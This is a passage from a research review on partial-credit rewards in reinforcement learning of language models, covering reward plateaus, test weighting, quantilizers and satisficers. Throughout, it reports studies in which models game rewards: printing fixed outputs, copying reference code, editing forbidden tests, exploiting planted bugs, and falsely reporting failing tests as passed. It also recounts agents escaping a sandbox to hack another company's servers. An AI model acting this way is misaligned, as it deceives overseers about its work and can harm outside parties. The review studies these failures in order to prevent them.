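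Li and colleagues found at least three distinct pass rates in 77.5 per cent of the groups of 16 programs that had any difference in reward. This ruled out the possibility that a program's tests mostly passed or failed together, in which case the scores would have been close to binary and partial credit would have added little.

They then examined whether the signal pointed towards full solutions. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and 392 problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. For each problem, DeepSeek-R1 supplied a full solution y*, which they kept out of training. They made one small GRPO update on the failed programs and measured how it changed the log-probability of y*:

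Δ = log π_new(y*) − log π_old(y*).

The changes clustered near zero. Adding a reworded copy of the full solution to the group shifted them clearly upwards under either reward.

A little algebra shows what a value near zero means. For a small step of size η,

Δ ≈ η Σ A_i s_i,

where A_i is the advantage of program i, and s_i measures how much raising the probability of program i also raises that of y*. (It is the inner product of two gradients, and plays the part that the inner product of feature vectors has in the stalling theory of Shang and colleagues.) GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. The total is therefore positive only if the programs with higher pass rates also tend to have more in common with the full solution. In these groups, that tendency was very weak.

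The paper's explanation is that failed programs push the model in conflicting directions. One problem requires a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A program that relied on dividing very large integers passed 84 per cent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another was closer to the right method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Pass-rate reward made the first program more likely and the second less likely.

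Li and colleagues argue that such conflicts are common. They updated the model on one program at a time for 20 problems and found that, within many groups, some updates raised the probability of y* and others lowered it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every group contains both positive and negative advantages. The updates would therefore have mixed signs even if all 16 programs were equally similar to the full solution.

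Their other analysis is better evidence. They had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the full solution, then sorted the programs into helpful and harmful ones. A small patch might fix a helpful program. Harmful programs used a different algorithm, fitted the tests without solving the problem, or were too slow. Both kinds appeared on 318 of the 392 problems. On 116 of those (36.5 per cent), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. On 225 of the 392 (57 per cent), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

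The second figure depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 in place of DeepSeek-R1, it fell to between 21 and 27 per cent, depending on the prompt, while the first figure stayed between 29 and 37 per cent across all judges and prompts. The first figure also means that in nearly two thirds of the mixed groups, the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one, so pass rate is a weak guide to how close a program is to a full solution. This is compatible with both the faster start and the lack of a lasting gain.

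### Easy tests outnumber hard ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, trace part of the problem to the mix of tests. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the tests a program passes, where test j has weight w_j and a fraction ρ_j of the sampled programs pass it. The group's average reward is then

r̄ = Σ w_j ρ_j.

Training reinforces only programs that score above this average. If most tests are easy, they make up most of the average, so a program exceeds it mainly by passing more easy tests. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias. They measured the share of easy tests with Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of contest problems, counting a test as easy if more than 80 per cent of sampled programs passed it. On 53 per cent of the problems, over nine tenths of the tests were easy before training. During training, tests of medium difficulty became easy too, which raised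 the share further.

In one of their examples, 95 per cent of programs pass each of 100 easy tests, and 20 per cent pass the one hard test. The average program passes 95.2 of the 101 tests, or 94 per cent. A program that passes the hard test but fails ten easy ones scores 91 out of 101, or 90 per cent. Because that is below average, pass-rate reward makes this program less likely, even though it passes the test that 80 per cent of programs fail.

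Giving the hard test more weight does not necessarily fix this. With weights of 0.67 for the hard test and 0.15 for each easy one, the program scores 14.17, below the average of 14.38. Their method, VeRPO, addresses this by dividing each weight by an estimate of how many tests have a similar pass rate. Together, the 100 easy tests then count for little more than one of them did before. The program now scores 0.81, above the average of 0.28, so training reinforces it.

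They trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards, allowing up to four attempts per problem with test results in between. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, the success rates were:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Binary reward with GRPO | 31.6% |
| Raw pass rate | 29.4% |
| Tests weighted by difficulty | 35.2% |
| Tests weighted by difficulty and by the number of similar tests | 37.6% |
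| VeRPO without its partial credit | 34.7% |
| Full VeRPO, which adds a binary reward to the weighted tests | 40.4% |

VeRPO reached 34.7 per cent without partial credit, so about 3 of the 8.8 points between the first row and the last came from other changes to the algorithm. Adding the raw pass rate brought it to 35.8 per cent, and adding the reweighted partial credit brought it to 40.4. How the tests were weighted therefore mattered much more than the presence of partial credit.

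This is evidence against a fixed ceiling, but most of it comes from the setting where the model gets several attempts. When the model had a single attempt in training and testing, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, VeRPO beat binary reward by an average of only 1.26 points across the benchmarks.

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with agents that repair faults in software repositories. Most tests in a repository pass before the agent changes anything, and only a few check the requested repair. An agent that leaves the code alone therefore gets most of the pass-rate reward, while one that attempts a repair risks breaking something and losing credit. Training on the raw pass rate collapsed quickly.

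Xu and colleagues' method treats tests that the same set of patches pass as one group, so a hundred tests of one function no longer count a hundred times. It gives more weight to groups that fewer kinds of patch pass. It also credits good intermediate states of the code, even if the agent spoils them later. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the method scored 38.3 per cent at one attempt and 62.8 per cent at eight, compared with 34.6 and 56.8 per cent for binary reward. An adapted version of VeRPO matched binary reward at one attempt on that benchmark. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, however, it scored 19.5 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for binary reward and 20.2 per cent for Xu and colleagues' method.

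### A reward of 0.6 and no correct answers

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematics experiment in which the average reward climbed to about 0.6 while the rate of correct answers was zero. This looks like a classic partial-credit plateau.

The task was a single 2025 AIME problem, to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 67 solutions and the other contains 51. Both include (0, 0), so the total is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

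A language model judge checked for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer earned 1. The answer 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6 before any deductions, regardless of the working. The five steps also add up to 0.6, so the policy had collected nearly all the reward it could get without the correct answer. The average alone does not show whether it worked through the steps or answered 118.

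Before reinforcement learning, Clay and colleagues had trained this model, a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to avoid the correct answer. It gave that answer in none of 128 samples. Binary reward also left it at zero. Without the suppression, the same model started at 3.9 per cent and reached 92.2 per cent with partial credit, compared with 10.2 per cent with binary reward. The suppression is therefore the likely obstacle, and partial credit enabled the ordinary model to learn.

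They do warn that partial credit itself could cause plateaus. If each step earned the same amount, such as 0.15, a policy might complete three steps and stop, because the reward would be "good enough" and the extra work might not be worth it. They therefore make later steps worth more. This is a reason for the design, not a finding, since they report no run with equal rewards for each step.

On a simpler task in the same paper, reproducing a line from a film, partial credit helped one model but not another. The reward depended on how many character edits the output needed to match the line. Qwen3-1.7B, which produced the line about 0.5 per cent of the time at first, reached 48.8 per cent with this reward and 10 per cent with an all-or-nothing one. Qwen3-8B never produced the line at first and stayed at zero with both. The paper concludes that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach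 behaviour that is extremely rare in the initial policy, but the larger model's results show that rewarding closeness in spelling was not always enough.

### Dense rewards that were zero too

Some forms of partial credit give nothing to a policy that always fails. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested this on a graph-search task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each graph had a central node with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The prompt listed the connections, and the model had to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. At first, it never succeeded.

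The model's success rate was zero after training with each of four methods. One used ordinary binary reward, two gave credit for individual reasoning steps, and one encouraged at least one success among several attempts.

The credit for a reasoning step was

V(after the step) − V(before the step),

where V is the estimated chance of success from that point. To estimate it, they let a model finish the response three times and counted the successes. If every continuation fails, V is zero before and after each step, and so is the credit. Pass-rate reward doesn't depend on full solutions in this way.

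Prakash and Buvanesh then had two stronger models write the continuations. These models solved the task about 65 and 85 per cent of the time, so half or more of the steps received non-zero credit. The policy still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models were too unlike the policy, since a step that helps one model succeed may not help another.

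The model learned the original task with ordinary binary reward once the training data included an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes. A model trained only on these smaller graphs also solved about 65 per cent of the larger ones.

Adding graphs that were too easy did not help. When the added graphs had either two branches of five nodes or five branches of two, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5. Every response earned either 0 or 1, and the model was solving the easy half of the problems and failing the hard half, which produced a curve that looks like a partial-credit plateau. When the easy graphs had two branches, the model often explored only two before answering, which was enough for those graphs. When the mixture contained all three kinds of easier graph along with the hard ones, the model learned to solve them all. The researchers acknowledge that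 the evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task.

### Why the switch worked on Manufactoria

No one has run an experiment that explains why switching to binary reward led to a breakthrough on Manufactoria but little improvement on the mixed problems. The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this, but the explanations below are inferences.

All 742 HAS puzzles require the same method. Once the model writes a program with the right fallback links and earns a reward, what it learns applies to nearly every other puzzle. LeetCode and contest problems need many different algorithms, so the model may learn little from its first success on one that helps with the next. Even if it did suddenly start solving individual problems, it would do so at different times, and the average would rise gradually.

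The models also started with different abilities. The HAS model needed the warm-up because it never succeeded at first. Binary reward worked from the beginning on the mixed problems, which means the models could already solve some of them, so a warm-up had less to add.

Li and colleagues' run may have ended too soon for its hardest problems. It trained on the mixed problems for 512 steps after the switch, slightly longer than the flat stretch of about 450 steps on HAS, but the mixed set is nearly five times as large. If training drew the problems evenly, each mixed problem came up about nine times after the switch, for about 150 attempts. Each HAS puzzle came up about 29 times during the flat stretch alone, for about 465 attempts, and a success on any puzzle could help with the others.

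Sun and colleagues also built five families of contest problems that could be used to separate these explanations. Each family has about 500 problems that share one core algorithm. If the switch produced a jump on one family but not on an equally large and equally hard mixture of all five, the shared algorithm would be the most likely reason.

### Ceilings that partial credit does not explain

If partial credit were hiding an ability, removing it should raise performance. On the mixed programming problems, removing it let the model solve a few more problems with 16 attempts, but almost no more with one. The suppressed AIME model and the graph-search model also scored zero with binary reward. The limit in these cases came from the whole training set-up, including the starting model, the problems, the algorithm and the number of steps, rather than from partial credit hiding an ability.

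That doesn't mean the models could do no better. The graph-search model could learn the task from better-chosen problems, and the coding models improved further with better-weighted tests. The coding gains came from refining partial credit, whereas the false-ceiling reading would recommend removing it. An evaluator who finds a plateau should run the same training with binary reward to learn whether partial credit is responsible, but matching plateaus would not show that the model can't improve further.

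A shared ceiling doesn't support the view that plateaus are useful restraint either. If a policy finds almost the same full solutions under both rewards, neither reward restrains it more than the other. And the harmful programs that pass-rate reward sometimes favoured could include ones that fitted the tests without solving the problem, which restraint should prevent.

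## Lua programs that printed "0": does partial credit reduce cheating or invite it?

A model can earn some kinds of partial credit without attempting the task. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming contest problems in Lua, a language that makes up about half a per cent of a large public collection of code. A program that passed every test earned 1. In two of the runs, a program that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. The model learned to collect the 0.2, and the responses the researchers inspected often offered a "draft" program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

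Both runs ended with fewer full solutions than a run that rewarded only full solutions:

| Reward | Codeforces test problems solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions only | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| 0.2 for running without an error, first run | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| 0.2 for running without an error, second run | 15.62% | 20.16% |

There are 105 Codeforces test problems, so the drop is from about 26 problems to between 14 and 16. The LiveCodeBench results are less clear, because two other runs without partial credit, with the same group size and temperature, scored 19.87 and 21.58 per cent, which puts one of the partial-credit runs within the normal spread. The model solved 11 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems before training, so it still learned to write full solutions under partial credit, and this was not a partial-credit plateau in the strict sense. During training,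 the reward from the 0.2 component rose faster than the reward from full solutions.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests. Most prompts included one sample input with its correct output, so the model could write a program that just printed that output, and it was very likely to learn this kind of trick too. They went back to binary reward, which was enough even when the model rarely succeeded at first. In Fortran, only 0.09 per cent of the untrained model's programs passed all the tests. Training with binary reward and a prompt that listed common Fortran mistakes raised its LiveCodeBench score from about 0 to 15 per cent.

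### When a draft pays better than an attempt

The 0.2 seems too small to compete with a full reward of 1, but a little algebra shows when it can. Let p be the probability that an honest attempt solves the problem, and c the share of failed attempts that crash, time out or don't compile. An honest attempt then earns on average

p + 0.2(1 − c)(1 − p),

while a program that prints "0" earns 0.2 every time. The draft pays better when

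p < 0.2c / (0.8 + 0.2c).

If failed attempts never crash, the draft never scores higher on average than an attempt, because a failed attempt still scores 0.2 and a successful one scores more. If half of the failed attempts crash, the draft scores higher on average on any problem that the model solves less than 11 per cent of the time. If they all crash, the threshold is 20 per cent. A model working in an unfamiliar language makes many errors that cause crashes. In a sample of OCaml programs by the same untrained model, 55 per cent had syntax errors.

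GRPO divides rewards by their spread within a group, which amplifies the small reward for running cleanly. Each group in these runs had 32 programs. If none of them solves the problem and half run cleanly, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.1, so the clean programs have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. These advantages would be the same if running cleanly earned 1. If one program in the group solves the problem, its advantage is about 4.7, and that of the clean failures drops to 0.4. The size of the partial credit therefore matters only on problems that the model sometimes solves. On the rest, training reinforces clean failures as strongly as it would reinforce full solutions.

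A model that prints "0" has settled for a modest, reliable reward, as the restraint reading describes, but printing "0" is itself the exploit. The exploit is fairly harmless, since the program is labeled a draft and openly fails the tests. On ordinary coding problems, pass-rate reward had the subtler fault of pushing the model in conflicting directions. Pass-rate reward is also harder to exploit with a fixed output, which passes only the tests whose correct answer matches it, though on a problem with yes-or-no answers that could be half of them.

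### The case for rewarding honest failure

Partial credit might still reduce cheating of a more serious kind, in which a model that can't do a task produces something that the scorer mistakes for success. The best evidence for this comes from work on GPU programming. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on Nvidia's chips. Each task came with a working version in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, and the model had to replace it with a faster kernel. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

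S = 0.3 + (running time of the PyTorch version) / (running time of the kernel).

In early experiments, a model with seven billion parameters often cheated by copying the PyTorch version or by writing a broken kernel inside code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. A copy runs at the original speed and scores 1.3, which is hard to match without cheating. A correct kernel that runs half as fast as PyTorch scores only 0.8. Even the much stronger final model found a correct kernel in only 46 per cent of its runs on new tasks. Its average speed was 0.40 times PyTorch's, counting failures as zero, so its successful runs averaged about 0.87 times PyTorch's speed, which would score about 1.17.

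Baronio and colleagues say that reward hacking typically emerges when a task is beyond a model's ability. If every honest kernel fails, the copies are the only outputs with a positive reward, and GRPO increases their advantage by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 with one copy and 15 failures, the copy's advantage is about 3.9.

Partial credit could change this balance. Suppose eight of the 15 honest kernels nearly work and each earns 0.5. The copy's advantage falls to about 2.8, while each near miss has an advantage of about 0.5, for a total of about 3.9. Training then pushes harder towards honest attempts as a whole than towards copying, but the copy still has the largest advantage of any single output and would continue to gain. Baronio and colleagues did not test this, but their account of the cause implies that credit for honest near misses should help.

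Partial credit would help only if it were hard to earn without working toward a correct solution. When the model was rewarded for kernels that compiled or ran, it produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct, much as the Lua model produced programs that ran without solving anything.

They dealt with the cheating by moving to QwQ-32B, a more capable model, and by tightening the checks. Any response that called PyTorch's own operations, or contained code to fall back on them, now scored 0. They made both changes together and report no hacking rates, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model's greater ability. The stronger model also cheated in a subtler way. On tasks that combined several operations, it wrote kernels for the simple ones and left the expensive one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. This was real but partial work, and the original checks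 passed it as complete.

### Credit that depends on later success

Baronio and colleagues also describe a plateau. When the model had one attempt at each kernel, the reward levelled off after about 50 steps. Many kernels were a small fix away from working but earned nothing, and the working ones were slow because the model concentrated on correctness "rather than attempting a risky approach". The only risk was that a faster kernel might not work, so this caution differs from the restraint that some readers hope to find in plateaus. Raising the weight on correctness from 0.3 to 1 produced a plateau followed by a decline, since the model explored faster kernels less. Removing the weight altogether also produced a plateau.

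To get past the plateau, they let the model revise each kernel over four attempts and gave each attempt a share of the scores that came after it:

R_t = r_t + 0.4 r_{t+1} + 0.4² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the score of attempt t. Suppose the first two attempts fail, the third produces a correct kernel worth 1.3, and the fourth fails. The first attempt earns 0.16 × 1.3 = 0.21. A Lua draft earned almost exactly the same, but a series of drafts would earn nothing under this reward, because a failed attempt gets credit only if a later kernel works. With this reward, training improved steadily. The model's best of 16 runs on each new task averaged 1.10 times PyTorch's speed, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on single attempts. Both models found a correct kernel for 82 per cent of the tasks.

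This kind of credit still depends on a sound final check. If a copied kernel counts as correct, the attempts that led up to it earn credit too.

### Harder games, more cheating

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested the link between difficulty and cheating more directly. They had language models play text versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, with access to a simulated file system where they had planted a solution file and a copy of the game's source code with an exploitable bug. In Wordle, for example, the game used letters from the secret word to fill out any guess that was too short. Because the researchers had planted the exploits, their software could record each use without relying on another model's judgement.

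Each game had five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, the number of guesses fell from six to two. The Tower of Hanoi grew from three disks to seven, and the 15-puzzle was scrambled with 5 random moves at the easiest level and 50 at the hardest. Five models played each game ten times at each level, for 750 runs in all. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty. In one transcript of Wordle with two guesses, the model read the source code, noticed the bug and planned to use it, then looked for a file with the answer.

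This is good evidence that difficulty matters, though ten runs per setting is few and the measure is somewhat noisy. Opening the solution file counts as cheating even if the model did so out of something like curiosity, and a weaker model may trigger the bug by mistake. Roth and colleagues acknowledge both problems. When they explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behaviour, all five models cheated less, but cheating did not disappear.

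Raising the stakes changed the rate of cheating surprisingly little, whether the prompt promised rewards and punishments or told the model that its existence depended on winning. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less when the stakes were higher. This counts against the idea that models cheat because they have too much to lose, so promising them something for second place might reduce cheating less than making the task easier would.

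Ability does not fully explain how often models cheat either. On the full benchmark of 21 games, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-Codex won almost the same share of their games without cheating (52.3 and 52.6 per cent), but GPT-5.4 cheated in 8.5 per cent of runs and GPT-5-Codex in 23.3 per cent.

### A way to stop and report

An honest model also needs something to do when it can't succeed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studies this with programming tasks that a model can't complete honestly. It takes problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a single test requires the wrong value. In another, two tests require different results from the same input. The model is told to follow the instructions over the tests, so it can pass only by cheating.

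On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time when one test was wrong and 54 per cent when two tests conflicted. Some models mostly edited the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognized the test inputs or returned objects that counted as equal to anything.

In the standard set-up, a model that failed received feedback and had to continue, with up to ten submissions. Zhong and colleagues then let the model end the run at once by requesting human intervention. On the tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the ordinary versions of the tasks fell by a fairly small amount.

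Other changes to the set-up also affected cheating. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised cheating on tasks with conflicting tests from 33 to 38 per cent. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but somewhat lowered honest performance. Instructing the model to stop and explain any flaw reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 per cent on the easier LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests.

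Like partial credit, the option to stop offers an alternative to both success and cheating. But Zhong and colleagues did not train the models or reward them for stopping. Rewarding it during training could go wrong in the same way as the Lua drafts. If success earned 1, stopping 0.2 and failure nothing, stopping would earn more on average than trying on every problem the model solves less than a fifth of the time. A developer might avoid this by rewarding stopping only on deliberately impossible tasks, where it is known to be the right response.

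Pass-rate reward would also reduce the incentive to cheat on these tasks. If one test in ten is wrong, an honest program gets 0.9 and a cheating one gets 1, so cheating adds only 0.1. With binary reward, it adds a full point. However, GRPO can cancel this benefit because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 programs honestly get 0.9 and one gets 1 by cheating, the cheating program's advantage is about 3.9, the same as if the other 15 had got 0. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give it an advantage of 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second. Whether partial credit reduces the incentive to cheat can therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the reward.

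### An internal signal that rises before cheating

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for changes inside the model that could explain why difficulty leads to cheating. They had three open models write short stories in which an everyday task, such as tuning a piano, was going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They then averaged the models' internal activations over each kind of story and took the difference to get a direction they call "task badness". To check it, they showed the models a message about failed tests. The signal along this direction rose with the number of failures, up to about ten, but not with the number of seconds the tests had taken.

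As Qwen3.6-27B worked on an impossible SWE-bench task, the signal rose from about 3.8 to 6.1 per cent of the total size of the activations in the ten turns before the model first edited a test file. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 points over a comparable period. After the model had cheated, the signal fell to 0.8 per cent by the end of the run, close to its level on solvable tasks. In runs that kept failing honestly, it stayed at 5.6 per cent. But a high signal didn't make cheating inevitable, since nearly three quarters of the honest runs reached the level at which other runs cheated.

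To test whether the signal helps cause cheating, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added or subtracted the direction while the model worked. On a task where Qwen normally cheated 97 per cent of the time, subtracting a moderate amount lowered the rate to 39 per cent. Subtracting a random direction had no effect, and subtracting one built to represent impossible tasks lowered the rate only to 80 per cent. On another task, adding the original direction raised cheating from 41 to 87 per cent. With the moderate subtraction, the model still identified the tests as contradictory but kept trying honest fixes for longer.

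Subtracting twice as much eliminated cheating on the first task, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

The results varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the signal was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 18.7 to 4.0 per cent, but adding it didn't increase cheating. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, changing the signal could raise or lower cheating on one task but had no effect on another, where the instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was allowed. In Qwen, the changes that affected cheating were about ten times larger than the signal's natural rise before a hack, so the signal probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without intervention.

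Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that if cheating lowers the signal and also earns reward, reinforcement learning on very hard tasks could strengthen the path from repeated failure to cheating. Credit for honest work might weaken that path by reinforcing runs that keep trying, but it would not change what the model reads during a run. They suggest changing how an agent learns of its failures. A message that nine of ten tests have passed might do more than a reward the agent never sees.

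This remains an inference, because the experiments on games, impossible tasks and internal signals all used models that had finished training. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did train the same model with and without partial credit, but they counted full solutions, not exploits. Partial credit led to fewer full solutions, but this doesn't show how often each version of the model cheated.

### How an exploit takes over

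If partial credit does hold cheating back, stronger optimization may still undo it. Under the growth rule of Shang and colleagues, a plateau of honest work only delays a better-paid exploit, and the rule also predicts how the delay would end. Suppose the policy has just two outputs with separate features, honest partial work worth v and an exploit worth 1, and let ε be the exploit's probability. The exploit's probability then grows at the rate

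dε/dt = 2(1 − v) ε²(1 − ε)².

With v = 0.8, the exploit takes about 2,260 units of time to go from a probability of 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, but only another 270 to reach 50 per cent and 270 more to reach 99 per cent. Someone watching this run would see almost nothing but honest work for a long time, then a rapid switch to cheating, although neither the reward nor the strength of the optimization had changed. Raising the partial credit to v = 0.9 doubles the length of every stage, but the exploit still comes to dominate.

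In a real run the switch could come sooner. If each output had a 0.1 per cent chance of using the exploit, the exploit would appear in about one in every 63 groups of 16 outputs. If the honest outputs in that group all earned the same partial credit, GRPO would give the exploit an advantage of 3.9. Hundreds of steps of flat reward and honest outputs are therefore weak evidence that the model will stay honest.

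Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt described abrupt shifts of a different kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents of varying capability in simulated environments with flawed rewards. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and sometimes their behaviour changed sharply once capability passed a threshold. A model that looks safe at one size may therefore behave differently at a larger one.

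More recent evidence from language models is mixed. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. A developer may therefore be able to reduce cheating while increasing capability. On tasks with an honest solution, a stronger model fails less often and so has fewer occasions to cheat, but it is also better at finding exploits. The CUDA experiments are consistent with both effects, since the larger model could write working kernels and still found a way to leave the hardest operation undone.

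Ease of access also matters. Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the solution file in Wordle. Two of their five models always opened it when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. The other three used it less as it became harder to find.

These three models also played ten games in a row while remembering the earlier ones. They often played several games before they first cheated, but after that they almost always cheated again. No training took place between the games, so the growth rule can't explain this switch. The switch does show that a model's honesty early in a long run may be weak evidence of how it will behave later.

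Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents facing a very difficult cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and hacked into another company's servers instead of settling for a modest score. Partial credit can give honest work a higher reward than failure, but ordinary training still favours any exploit with a higher reward than honest work. Mild optimization is a theoretical approach meant to limit this pressure towards higher reward.

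## Quantilizers and satisficers: does a plateau have the safety they promise?

The view of a plateau as useful restraint draws on two older ideas about agents that stop short of the best option. A satisficer accepts anything good enough, while a quantilizer picks at random from the higher-scoring part of a distribution of actions that people already trust. Only the quantilizer has a proven limit on harm. The literature on both concerns agents choosing actions and doesn't mention partial-credit plateaus, so applying it to plateaus requires a further inference.

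### Stopping at good enough

Satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organizations make decisions. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) traces the idea to his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*, and Simon named it in 1956. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he questioned whether economists were realistic to assume that a decision maker knows the options well, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. A satisficer needs much less, because it sets a threshold and takes the first option that clears it, as a person selling a house might accept the first offer above a certain price.

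Reinforcement learning has no such threshold. Once a policy averages a reward of 0.8, training no longer reinforces outputs worth 0.8 but still reinforces outputs worth 1. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.8 would stop improving at that point.

A reward with a built-in threshold doesn't turn training into satisficing either. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, explains why using the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds no utility. But the AI still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars made success slightly more certain, that would be the best plan. Binary reward has the same form, and training on it pushes the success rate towards 1.

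The entry also describes a rule that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. The rule lets the AI paint one car and stop, which is mild optimization in the entry's sense. It equally allows an extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success.

Thresholds can also affect strong and weak agents differently. A commenter on *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by AI safety researcher Ryan Carey, imagined teachers who earn a bonus if their students' test scores pass a cutoff. Good teachers who care about real learning can earn it without teaching to the test, but weak teachers still teach to the test because it improves their chances. By the same logic, a threshold reduces the incentive to cheat only on tasks that a model can do honestly. Carey replied that quantilization is closer to hiring at random from the teachers who score above a threshold, and that this works best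 when the pool contains a limited amount of faked performance.

### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market. If the AI maximizes a utility function that counts only money, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

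A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution γ over actions, such as how likely people are to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that γ includes. If ordinary traders very rarely do anything that crashes a market, a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely do so either.

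The proof is short. Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out. It can't be negative, but nobody needs to know what it is. Keeping the top fraction q and rescaling gives each kept action the probability γ(a)/q. Discarded actions get zero, and an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left. Writing P for the quantilizer's distribution,

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.

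Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost of the trusted distribution. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times.

Suppose the base distribution γ covers 1,000 equally likely actions, of which one does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none. The expected harm under γ is 1. If the harmful action also has the highest utility, a maximizer takes it every time, and the expected harm is 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it once in 100 times on average, so the expected harm is 10.

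The cap on probabilities is also necessary if any action could be harmful. If an agent took some action more than 1/q times as often as γ does, and only that action were harmful, the expected harm would exceed the limit. An agent that respects the cap gets the most utility by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows, as a quantilizer does.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, apply the same reasoning to errors in a reward. If a proxy overrates actions from the trusted distribution by at most c on average, it overrates a quantilizer's actions by at most c/f on average, where f is the fraction kept. A designer who can tolerate an average error of r can set f = c/r. With c = 0.02 and r = 0.2, the quantilizer would keep the top tenth. But they ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate c. They also worry that designers could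 keep lowering f to improve apparent performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### The bound applied to a plateau

The proof uses only the cap on how much more likely each action has become, so it also applies to a trained policy, with the initial policy π₀ in place of the trusted distribution. If training has made no output more than K times as likely as it was under π₀, the expected cost is at most K times its initial value.

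When a policy settles completely on one output y, the probability of y rises to 1, so K = 1/π₀(y). The average harm can then be at most 5 times what it was if y had an initial probability of 0.2, and at most 100 times if y started at 0.01. If the initial policy produced y a fifth of the time, y can't be more than five times as harmful as the average output, or the average would have been higher.

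This gives the restraint view some mathematical support. In the worked example on instruction following, the mediocre output started with a probability of 0.2 and the full solution with 0.01, so settling on the mediocre output has the tighter limit on harm. Under the narrow conditions of the stalling theorem, with the same rewards, the mediocre output starts above 0.9 and K is at most about 1.1. But these limits only describe the worst case. A full solution is usually what the designer wanted, and having a looser limit doesn't make it harmful.

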